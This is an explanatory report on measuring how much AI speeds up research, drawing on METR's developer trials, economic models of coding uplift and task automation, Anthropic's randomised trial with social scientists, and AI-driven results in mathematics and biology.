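where *s* is the coding speed-up and *R* the researcher uplift. Kwa set code output to 8 and found the speed-up and the uplift that fit each elasticity.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
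| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is of little use without other work, as in the second row, researchers will have moved most of their coding time to other work. Coding must then have become about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That speed-up frees a lot of time for other work, and research output still rises 2.75 times. If code is a good substitute for other work, as in the fourth row, researchers will have put most of their time into coding. Coding then needs to be only 4.8 times faster to explain the eightfold increase in code, and research output again rises close to 2.8 times.

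The close agreement is partly luck. When the elasticity is near 1, a small change in it changes the uplift in proportion to −ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2, where *M* is the multiple of code output. This expression is zero when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold figure. If code output had risen fiftyfold, the uplift would be 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 13.5 with an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

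The eightfold increase in code output also rules out an elasticity of zero (perfect complements), where code output and other work grow in proportion. Other work already filled half the week, so even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double that work, and with it their code output. Kwa also finds it implausible that coding has become more than 23 times faster or that contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it, and so puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher.

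This reasoning depends on people writing only the code they need. Someone who was sure that code and other work were close to perfect complements could instead conclude from the same figure that most of the extra code was surplus. We can't tell from the number of lines which conclusion is right.

### How much of the extra code counts?

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Kwa's best evidence was a METR experiment from early 2025, in which ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it. With AI, they wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code per task, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code as before, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

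But wordiness probably can't explain the whole rise. Code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Wordiness could explain that later growth only if the newer models wrote much longer code than the models just before them, and Kwa's impression is that they don't.

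A second problem is that some code does something new but hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The CES model accounts for some of this, because each additional piece of code adds less value in the model. Such code is also unlikely to be worthless if people choose their work sensibly. If AI makes it 25 times faster to write, an hour spent on it produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. Someone who chooses that over an hour of important coding by hand must value the results at least as much, so each of those 25 hours of work is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of important coding.

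AI may also help least with the most important code. Kwa modelled this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming a much smaller speed-up for high-stakes work. If each took half of coding time before AI, the eightfold output implies that low-stakes code became about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. The uplift is then 2.49, close to his overall estimate of 2.5. Other plausible divisions give 2.33 to 2.66.

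All these models assume that researchers divide their time to advance the research as much as possible. But people may also code because it is fun, or because colleagues can see and count their output. Kwa thinks coding is often more enjoyable than it used to be, and that poor choices about time probably distort the figure more as AI gets faster.

Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very low value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Under Cobb-Douglas, that gives an uplift of only 1.6. He also questions the average itself, which covers everyone who contributed code in the past year and so can change when people start or stop coding, even if nobody becomes more productive.

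The objections concern the quality of the code and the choice of people, and Anthropic could measure both with its internal data. One test would be to remove every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code and compare how much remains. Until someone publishes results like that, an uplift between about 1.6 and 3 from coding agents fits the evidence, provided coding was about half the job.

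### The tasks machines leave to people

Coding is only one part of research, and machines have been taking over other parts for a long time. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In the paper's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

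How much AI helps research depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly a weak result on one task holds back the rest. Jones represents the last factor with a parameter *θ*. His main examples use *θ* = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

About a third of US research spending goes to things other than labour, which Jones uses as a rough figure for spending on machines. Suppose machines become infinitely good at their present tasks and people keep all of theirs. If every task kept its share of the budget, research would progress 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. But the laboratory would no longer have to pay for the machine tasks, so it could spend its whole budget on the human ones, up from two thirds. That would multiply the speed by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

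AI can't replace a telescope or a centrifuge, however intelligent it becomes. If it performs only half of the machine tasks, unlimited intelligence makes progress only 1.44 times as fast. Even that would make a large difference over time. Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

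The possible acceleration changes when machines also take over human tasks. The table shows the maximum acceleration in Jones's example, assuming machines are infinitely good at everything they do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

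The tasks left to humans limit how much research can gain, and halving their share quadruples the maximum gain. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% therefore increases the maximum a hundredfold, as much as raising it from zero to 90%.

Machines also have to be good at the tasks they take over. If a machine is barely worth using in place of a person, giving it more tasks brings no gain. In another of Jones's examples, machines that already do half of all research tasks take over the other half and do it equally well, but progress becomes only 2.25 times faster.

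Automating more tasks can partly make up for smaller productivity gains, and vice versa. In Jones's example, making progress ten times faster requires machines to become about 100 times more productive if they take over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times more productive if they take over 80%. If they take over less than roughly half, no productivity gain is enough.

These figures depend strongly on *θ*, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields by comparing teams made up of different people, and found about −1 in the typical field. But a machine that outperforms a person a thousandfold might affect the rest of the work differently.

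History gives some support to a low value. Jones notes that inverting the matrix behind a large statistical analysis would take a person a lifetime by hand but takes a computer a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much. AlphaFold brought a similarly large gain in predicting protein structures, but hasn't made drug design as a whole much faster. Both tools did a narrow set of tasks, so they illustrate the top row of the table better than the lower ones. Today's general-purpose AI may take over a much wider range of tasks.

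An elasticity of 0.5 is also at the bottom of the range Kwa considers plausible. At that value, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output implies an uplift of 2.75, and unlimited coding speed would raise it only to 4. Coding agents would therefore already have delivered most of their possible uplift, measured as a multiple. Larger gains would require AI to do the half of the job that isn't coding.

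As machines improve, their tasks become cheaper and the laboratory spends more of its budget on the work people still do. In the limit, the whole budget goes to that work. New machines can also create more work for people. In particle physics, computers took over enormous amounts of calculation, but according to the economist Bronwyn Hall, whose comments Jones discusses, people still do a large share of the important research tasks.

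## What happened in studies that timed people working with AI?

AI now seems to make people faster at many individual tasks. In the largest trial with researchers, social scientists who received an AI coding agent started 14% more projects, but six months later there was no measurable increase in their papers. Timing people has also become harder because many no longer want to work without AI.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

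METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. It paid 16 experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) $150 an hour to work on their own projects. Each developer listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. This made the two sets of tasks alike on average, so any difference in time came from the AI or from chance.

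Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. A task that would have taken an hour by hand took them about 71 minutes with AI, but they thought it had taken about 48.

The slowdown result is now dated, because it came from early-2025 models. The sample was also small, and the developers were working on code they already knew, where help from a model of that time was probably worth least. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because many later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. By METR's count in 2026, no other study had collected both people's estimates and measured times for the same work. We don't know whether the gap is as large with current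 tools.

### When developers stopped wanting to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied data on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
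|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. But METR considers the figures unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

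In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Nine of them take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial shows a saving of 5%. With all ten, the average saving per task would be 13.5%, and the total working time would fall by half, from 38 hours to about 19. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error in the average saving per task. The error in total hours saved could be much larger, because the missing tasks are the ones where AI saves the most time.

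METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with slow work. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on something else, so they couldn't easily report how long either had taken. A few produced work of different quality with AI, such as work with more tests or documentation, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

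METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. It thought developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

The update listed other ways to measure the effect, including records of real use, questionnaires, fixed tasks and trials that randomise people instead of tasks. Researchers tried all four in 2026.

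### Estimating time from transcripts

Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 transcripts of real work that seven of METR's technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. She had a language model, GPT-5, read a compressed version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand, so nobody had to work without AI. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero.

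Deng estimated how long the staff spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which a person typed at least one message. If a person directed three agents in the same window, Deng counted ten minutes, not thirty. The time by hand was about 1.5 to 13 times the time with AI, depending on the person.

Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the seven people became. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates she compared them with, and usually too high. Several staff members also estimated their own savings on particular days, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated figures. The ten-minute windows can err in either direction, because a one-line message counts as a full ten minutes, while half an hour of reading the agent's code without sending a message isn't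 counted at all.

The person with the highest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Developers in METR's trials did one task at a time, so the trials may have missed gains from running several agents at once. The work people give to a second or third agent may also matter less to them.

Seven people at one organisation are a very small sample, and they research AI for a living. Larger datasets are becoming available. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how the company let METR and two university groups study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

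### Why a threefold gain in speed can be worth much less

Two studies give an idea of how much AI-assisted work people would otherwise have skipped. One METR employee looked back at eight pieces of finished code and judged that 3.5 of them would not exist without AI. Writing those 3.5 by hand would have taken about 47% of the time needed for all eight. Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported in a survey that they would otherwise have skipped 27% of the work they did with Claude.

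Suppose someone works with AI for ten hours and produces what would have taken 30 hours by hand, a threefold gain in speed. If 47% of those 30 hours would have gone on extras, meaning work they wouldn't have done without AI, the rest comes to about 16 hours. The gain in value is then 1.6-fold if the extras are worthless, and threefold only if they are as valuable, hour for hour, as the rest.

METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, showed a gap of about this size between the median gains in speed (3x) and in value (1.4x to 2x). To measure value, METR asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work, what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The answers to the first two questions should have been roughly the inverse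 of each other, but noticeably were not. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the other answers suggested, because people working in parallel lose time to coordination, but the answers showed no clear sign of this. Respondents probably had a general impression of a gain and no particular number in mind.

The median respondent estimated in retrospect that the gain in value was 1.3x in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results can be true because the respondents were mostly different people doing different work, and they estimated value rather than time. The difference is still a reason to be careful with the same respondents' estimate of 2x for March 2026 and their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

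About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR thought that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one case, and it suspected that this person was producing more work rather than more valuable work.

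The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests that people find the tools very useful, but METR treats the answer as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of faster work.

### One task, two models

The selection problem mostly disappears if everyone has to do the same task and everyone gets AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this design. The task was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

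The pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Fable 5 users would be 1.8 times as fast as people without AI if Opus 4.6 gave no advantage, and 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 users were already 1.5 times as fast. A series of such comparisons could still track how much each new generation of models adds, even after nobody is willing to work without AI.

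A ratio of times can also be large when the results are close. Someone speeding up a script usually finds the easy improvements first. If the Opus 4.6 group made little progress in its last few hours, a slightly better result would be enough to put the Fable 5 group hours ahead. The task also has a clear numerical score, and models are strongest at that kind of work, so 1.8 may be too high for research in general.

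### Giving a coding agent to social scientists

Most of these studies measured tasks or asked for opinions. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers instead followed researchers for six months and counted their projects and papers. Anthropic thought coding agents might change empirical research far more than chatbots had, because an agent given a question and some data can write an analysis, run it, interpret the results and revise it.

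Starting in March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists at universities in the United States and Canada. They followed the 248 who already used coding agents separately, and randomly assigned 400 of the other 960 to receive Claude Code and 560 to a control group. The 400 got a tutorial and two months of Claude Max, a subscription worth about $200 in total. *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report and the most detailed account outside Anthropic, explains that the researchers randomised whole departments, so fewer people in the control group should have worked next door to someone with free access.

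All participants answered surveys at the start, after three months and after six. Lyttelton and Wilmers also asked them to share a recent empirical paper. At six months, 82% of the people with free access and 79% of the control group responded. The researchers had registered their outcomes and statistical models in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

MIT's business school funded the trial, and Anthropic supplied the accounts and the AI used in the analysis. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study. Any bias from these ties would more likely have exaggerated the benefits of Claude Code than understated them, so it is a poor explanation for the lack of extra papers.

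| Outcome after six months | People given Claude Code, compared with the control group | People already using coding agents, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers submitted or posted | +3.5% (−6.4% to +14.5%) | +27% |
| Quality of papers, in standard deviations | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Effort the papers represent, in standard deviations | +0.05 | +0.24 |

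"Papers" here includes working papers posted online, journal submissions and resubmissions. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the quality of the papers. It also estimated how much effort each would have taken a capable team with pre-2023 tools, to check whether people were using AI to attempt more ambitious work. Participants reported their own counts of projects and papers, and they may differ in what they count as starting a project.

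Only the middle column shows the effect of the experiment. Its interval for papers includes both zero and 14%, the rise in projects, so papers may have risen as much as projects did or not at all.

### Why the extra projects did not become extra papers

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* that a project started in March may not be ready to submit by September, with or without AI. That could explain the missing papers from new projects, but it explains less about older ones. Many participants must have had unfinished papers in March, and faster analysis should have helped them get some of these out by September.

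Another reason is that many of the people who received Claude Code did not use it regularly. At six months, 46% of them regularly used coding agents, compared with 27% of the control group, who had not been given free access. The trial therefore measured the effect of a 19-percentage-point rise in regular use, not the effect of using an agent every day.

If all the benefit had gone to those additional regular users, the effect on each of them would be about five times the group average. A 3.5% rise in papers would become 18%, with an interval from about −34% to +76%, which is too wide to be informative. A 14% rise in projects would become 74%. An increase that large is hard to believe, so occasional users probably gained something too, which would make five too high a multiplier.

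According to 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究*, a Chinese technology-news article, free access raised average use by about 0.9 hours a day, and in the researchers' model, three extra hours a day were associated with about one more project in six months. By that estimate, people with free access started an average of about 0.3 extra projects each. If this was a 14% increase, people usually started about two.

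Most participants also faced bigger obstacles than coding. Among those who did not use coding agents, 56% called getting data a moderate or major constraint and 49% said the same of writing, while only 34% named data cleaning and coding. Yet people with free access increased their AI use mainly on the technical steps.

| Step | Used AI, control group | Used AI, people given Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
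| Cleaning data | 25% | 34% |
| Analysis | 35% | 42% |
| Robustness checks | 28% | 39% |

Robustness checks test whether a result still holds when the assumptions change. The two groups hardly differed in how much they used AI to find ideas or design studies.

송 reports that 55% of people with free access found coding faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write. If writing was holding their papers back, they should have moved hours from coding to writing, as the researchers in the production-function examples did when extra code was of little use. The trial showed no clear shift of this kind. Perhaps the saved hours went into the new projects, each of which had its own data to clean.

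Amdahl's law can be used to estimate the gain when an agent helps with only the technical steps. If those steps make up 30% of the work on a paper and the agent makes them one and a half times faster, the whole paper goes about 1.11 times faster. If regular use rises by 19 percentage points, average output across the group then rises by around 2%. Even an agent that did the technical steps instantly would raise it by only about 8%. The trial's interval contains both figures, so the trial could easily have missed a modest gain.

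One result supports the idea that AI's effect depends on how people spend their time. Among participants who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial, access to Claude Code was associated with 23.6% more papers. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and dividing a sample in enough ways will eventually produce a group with a large effect by chance.

Claude Code ran in a terminal, a window for typing commands. The researchers suspect that this encouraged people to ask for code rather than for help finding a dataset or drafting a discussion section, but they did not test this. If they are right, the same model in a different program might have helped more with writing.

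The trial can't separate these explanations, though a longer follow-up could. If publication lags are the main reason, the extra projects should lead to extra papers during 2027. If getting data and writing limit how fast researchers finish papers, many of those projects will remain unfinished.

### Did coding agents make early adopters more productive?

The 248 people who already used coding agents did much better than the control group on every measure, and had 27% more papers. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for background characteristics, but they may not show what agents can do for someone who has learned to use them well.

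These people chose the tool themselves, which is a problem because researchers who adopt new software early may already be more productive, have more money and assistants, or work on questions better suited to it. Adoption was uneven. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often* reports that economists had the highest adoption rate, at 39%, and that men used the agents more than women even within the same discipline and career stage. Statistical adjustments can account for characteristics that researchers can record, such as discipline, gender and career stage, but they can do little about ambition or a talent for programming.

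The researchers who ran the trial interpret the difference as evidence of selection. The results from the randomised group support this, since free access raised the number of papers by 3.5%, not 27%, and left quality almost unchanged. But early adopters had more practice and used AI for a wider range of work, including handling text, writing and revising, while people with free access mostly added it to coding and analysis. Some of the 27% could therefore be a real effect of using agents for longer and for more of the job. Too few people in the randomised group became regular users to estimate precisely how much.

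The trial will also be difficult to repeat. Among participants without free access, including the early adopters, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. By the end of the trial, 14% of the control group were paying for Claude Max themselves.

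## Which kinds of research have sped up, and what holds the others back?

Mathematics and theoretical computer science have sped up the most. AI systems now solve famous open problems in these fields, and computers can check the solutions soon afterwards. In biology, chemistry and medicine, AI has made reading, analysis and design much faster, but most experiments still take about as long. Scientists report saving hours every week, and many have a growing list of ideas they haven't had time to test.

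### A proof on Sunday, checked on Monday

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture. A wave can become extremely intense when it comes to a focus, but according to the conjecture this can't last long, so at a typical moment the wave is much less concentrated than in the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On Sunday 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension. By Monday the proof was also in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, as 杨 (2026) reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

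The proof also settled two other central conjectures, because both follow from local smoothing. One, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved it in three dimensions the year before.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, also announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a program must assign "true" or "false" to each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Faster methods multiply it by less than 2. The hypothesis was that the work would grow exponentially with any method, by at least some fixed factor above 1 for each extra variable. With the new algorithm,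 the average factor per variable shrinks towards 1 as the puzzles get larger.

Hundreds of papers, in areas from databases to computational biology, had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Those problems may now have faster solutions, though 杨 notes that finding practical ones will take much more research. The result applies to very large puzzles, so it doesn't make today's software faster.

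Another laboratory, Anthropic, reached the same result independently. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic then published the refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

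On 6 October, OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

### How fast checking turns speed into results

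Quick answers are of little use if it takes years to find out which ones are right. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages, which few people could check. A computer verified it in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

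Suppose a model produces a plausible proof for each of 4,000 problems, but only one in ten is correct. If a mathematician needs a week to check each proof, checking them all takes about 77 years of work. A proof checker can reject the bad ones without anyone reading them. The model can also run the checker itself, find out which step failed and try again without waiting for a person.

Lean can do this because it accepts only very small steps that a computer can verify mechanically. People used to have to translate ordinary mathematical writing into those steps, which was slow and required expertise. AI now does much of this work too. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. By 9 November it could do the same job in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast.

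Axiom Math, a start-up, then translated the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Along the way, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Checking proofs was a bottleneck in mathematics, and it has sped up along with problem-solving.

Research that uses computer simulations and software is similar. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, a research economist at Google, says that computational fields can "close the entire loop in silico", meaning that a researcher can have an idea and test it without leaving the computer. Those fields can still run short of computing power or good data, and large simulations can be expensive.

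### What was left for people to do

Lean's computer check guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it matches the intended conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mismatch causes no error message, because the proof still establishes a true theorem about something else.

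According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the 372 results published on 6 October had a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The announcement of 26 October also included a physics result, a proof that the equations of quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force inside atomic nuclei) have a rigorous mathematical basis. OpenAI consulted a group of experts, including a Nobel laureate, about this proof.

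Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that, for an earlier batch of ten results, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the papers spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its crucial idea without explaining why it matters. Yuen adds that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

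Mathematicians need that understanding to use the idea on the next problem. OpenAI now sees developing it as a separate job. It describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it chose Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, and Ryan Williams. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry earlier in 2026, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*.

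Problem-solving in mathematics has therefore sped up more than mathematics as a whole. It is hard to estimate how much more, because nobody has measured how quickly people absorb the new results. Even so, others can rely on a proof once it has been checked, whereas in biology much of the experiment often remains to be done after a data analysis has been checked.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

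The best survey of this problem is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

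Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2. Checking the AI's output reduces this gain. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it gets a speed-up of 1.15.

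These are the scientists' own estimates, and people in METR's early trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. The scientists were also recruited through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The answers about bottlenecks may be more reliable, since scientists probably know whether they are waiting for a laboratory.

How researchers check a result depends on the field. A mathematician can run a proof through Lean, and a programmer can run tests. But to check an AI system's prediction of what a protein does, someone has to do an experiment: make the protein and test it in a living system. According to Gamble, scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation.

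Suppose a laboratory has ten new ideas a month and can test all ten. AI raises the number of ideas to 15, but the equipment and staff stay the same. After a year, 60 ideas are waiting, and the laboratory still completes ten tests a month.

The extra ideas can help if the laboratory chooses well among them. If one idea in ten works, ten tests a month produce one discovery. If AI can pick out ideas that work twice as often, the same ten tests produce two, without any experiment becoming faster. Codreanu thinks AI could help laboratories rank their hypotheses this way. His survey didn't examine the quality of the ideas waiting to be tested, so it's unknown how much laboratories could gain.

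However, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Such projects may succeed more often but lead to fewer important results.

### An enzyme found in 21 hours, with no known function

One of the most publicised biology results of 2026 shows the difference between finding something and knowing what it does. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that cuts the DNA of invading viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes.

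If every agent worked the whole time, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, about as many as one person works in ten years. Weeks later, in early October, the function of the new system was still unknown, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). To find an enzyme's function, biologists usually have to get cells to produce it, purify it and test which molecules it acts on. Adding agents can help biologists choose which tests to try first, but it doesn't make the cells grow faster.

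CRISPR itself took much longer. Biologists noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't show experimentally that the system protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Very few people studied it for much of that time, so slow laboratory work didn't cause most of the delay. Today a candidate that looks like CRISPR would get attention immediately.

Anthropic's account of the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's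 AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). The dispute affects the timing as well as the credit, because if people who already knew what to look for steered the agents, the 21 hours leave out the time those people took to learn it.

Data analysis has the same contrast between fast and slow steps, without the dispute. OpenAI worked with PerturbAI and Scripps Research on an experiment in which scientists had disrupted genes in mice and measured the effects in millions of brain cells. Thousands of agents analysed the data in 32 minutes and compared it with the scientific literature, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The agents needed existing data, and they produced a list of possible mechanisms for scientists to test.

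Anthropic's *accelerating scientific research* describes another case, in which a system called Biomni took 35 minutes to analyse more than 450 files from sensors worn by 30 people. A human expert would have needed an estimated three weeks. Counting 40-hour weeks, that is a task speed-up of about 200. The faster analysis doesn't shorten the time the 30 people have to wear the sensors.

### Anthropic's scenarios: twice the output, or sixteen times

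Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could increase research output in different fields. One of its lead authors is Benjamin Jones, the economist who modelled how the tasks left to humans limit research. The estimates draw on 207,049 research sessions from August and September, a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. A language model sorted each session by field and task, using a list of 7,262 research tasks with estimates of how much time scientists spend on each.

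Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) gives the main results of the model:

| Field | Output with current AI abilities, widely adopted | Output if AI did every non-physical step |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

The middle column shows what today's AI could do if scientists everywhere used it fully, not an increase that anyone has observed. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news article, current AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, with a median of 38%. If those hours dropped to zero, Amdahl's law would give speed-ups of about 1.4 to 2.1 times, close to the range in the table.

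The last column assumes much more capable AI, which could choose the question, design the study, interpret the results and write the paper. Chemistry gains less because scientists in chemistry, biology and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, such as preparing samples and running instruments. Under Amdahl's law, even if all their other work took no time, research would be at most 2.5 times as fast. The model's figure of three to four is higher, probably because it lets laboratories move their budgets to physical work, as Jones's earlier model did. In Jones's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the maximum speed-up would be 6.25 if physical work had a 40% share.

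The figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model. They held the research budget constant and didn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of hypotheses. Hypothesis quality could matter a great deal, because twice as many papers would produce much less than twice the progress if the additional papers tested weaker ideas. The researchers present the results as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts.

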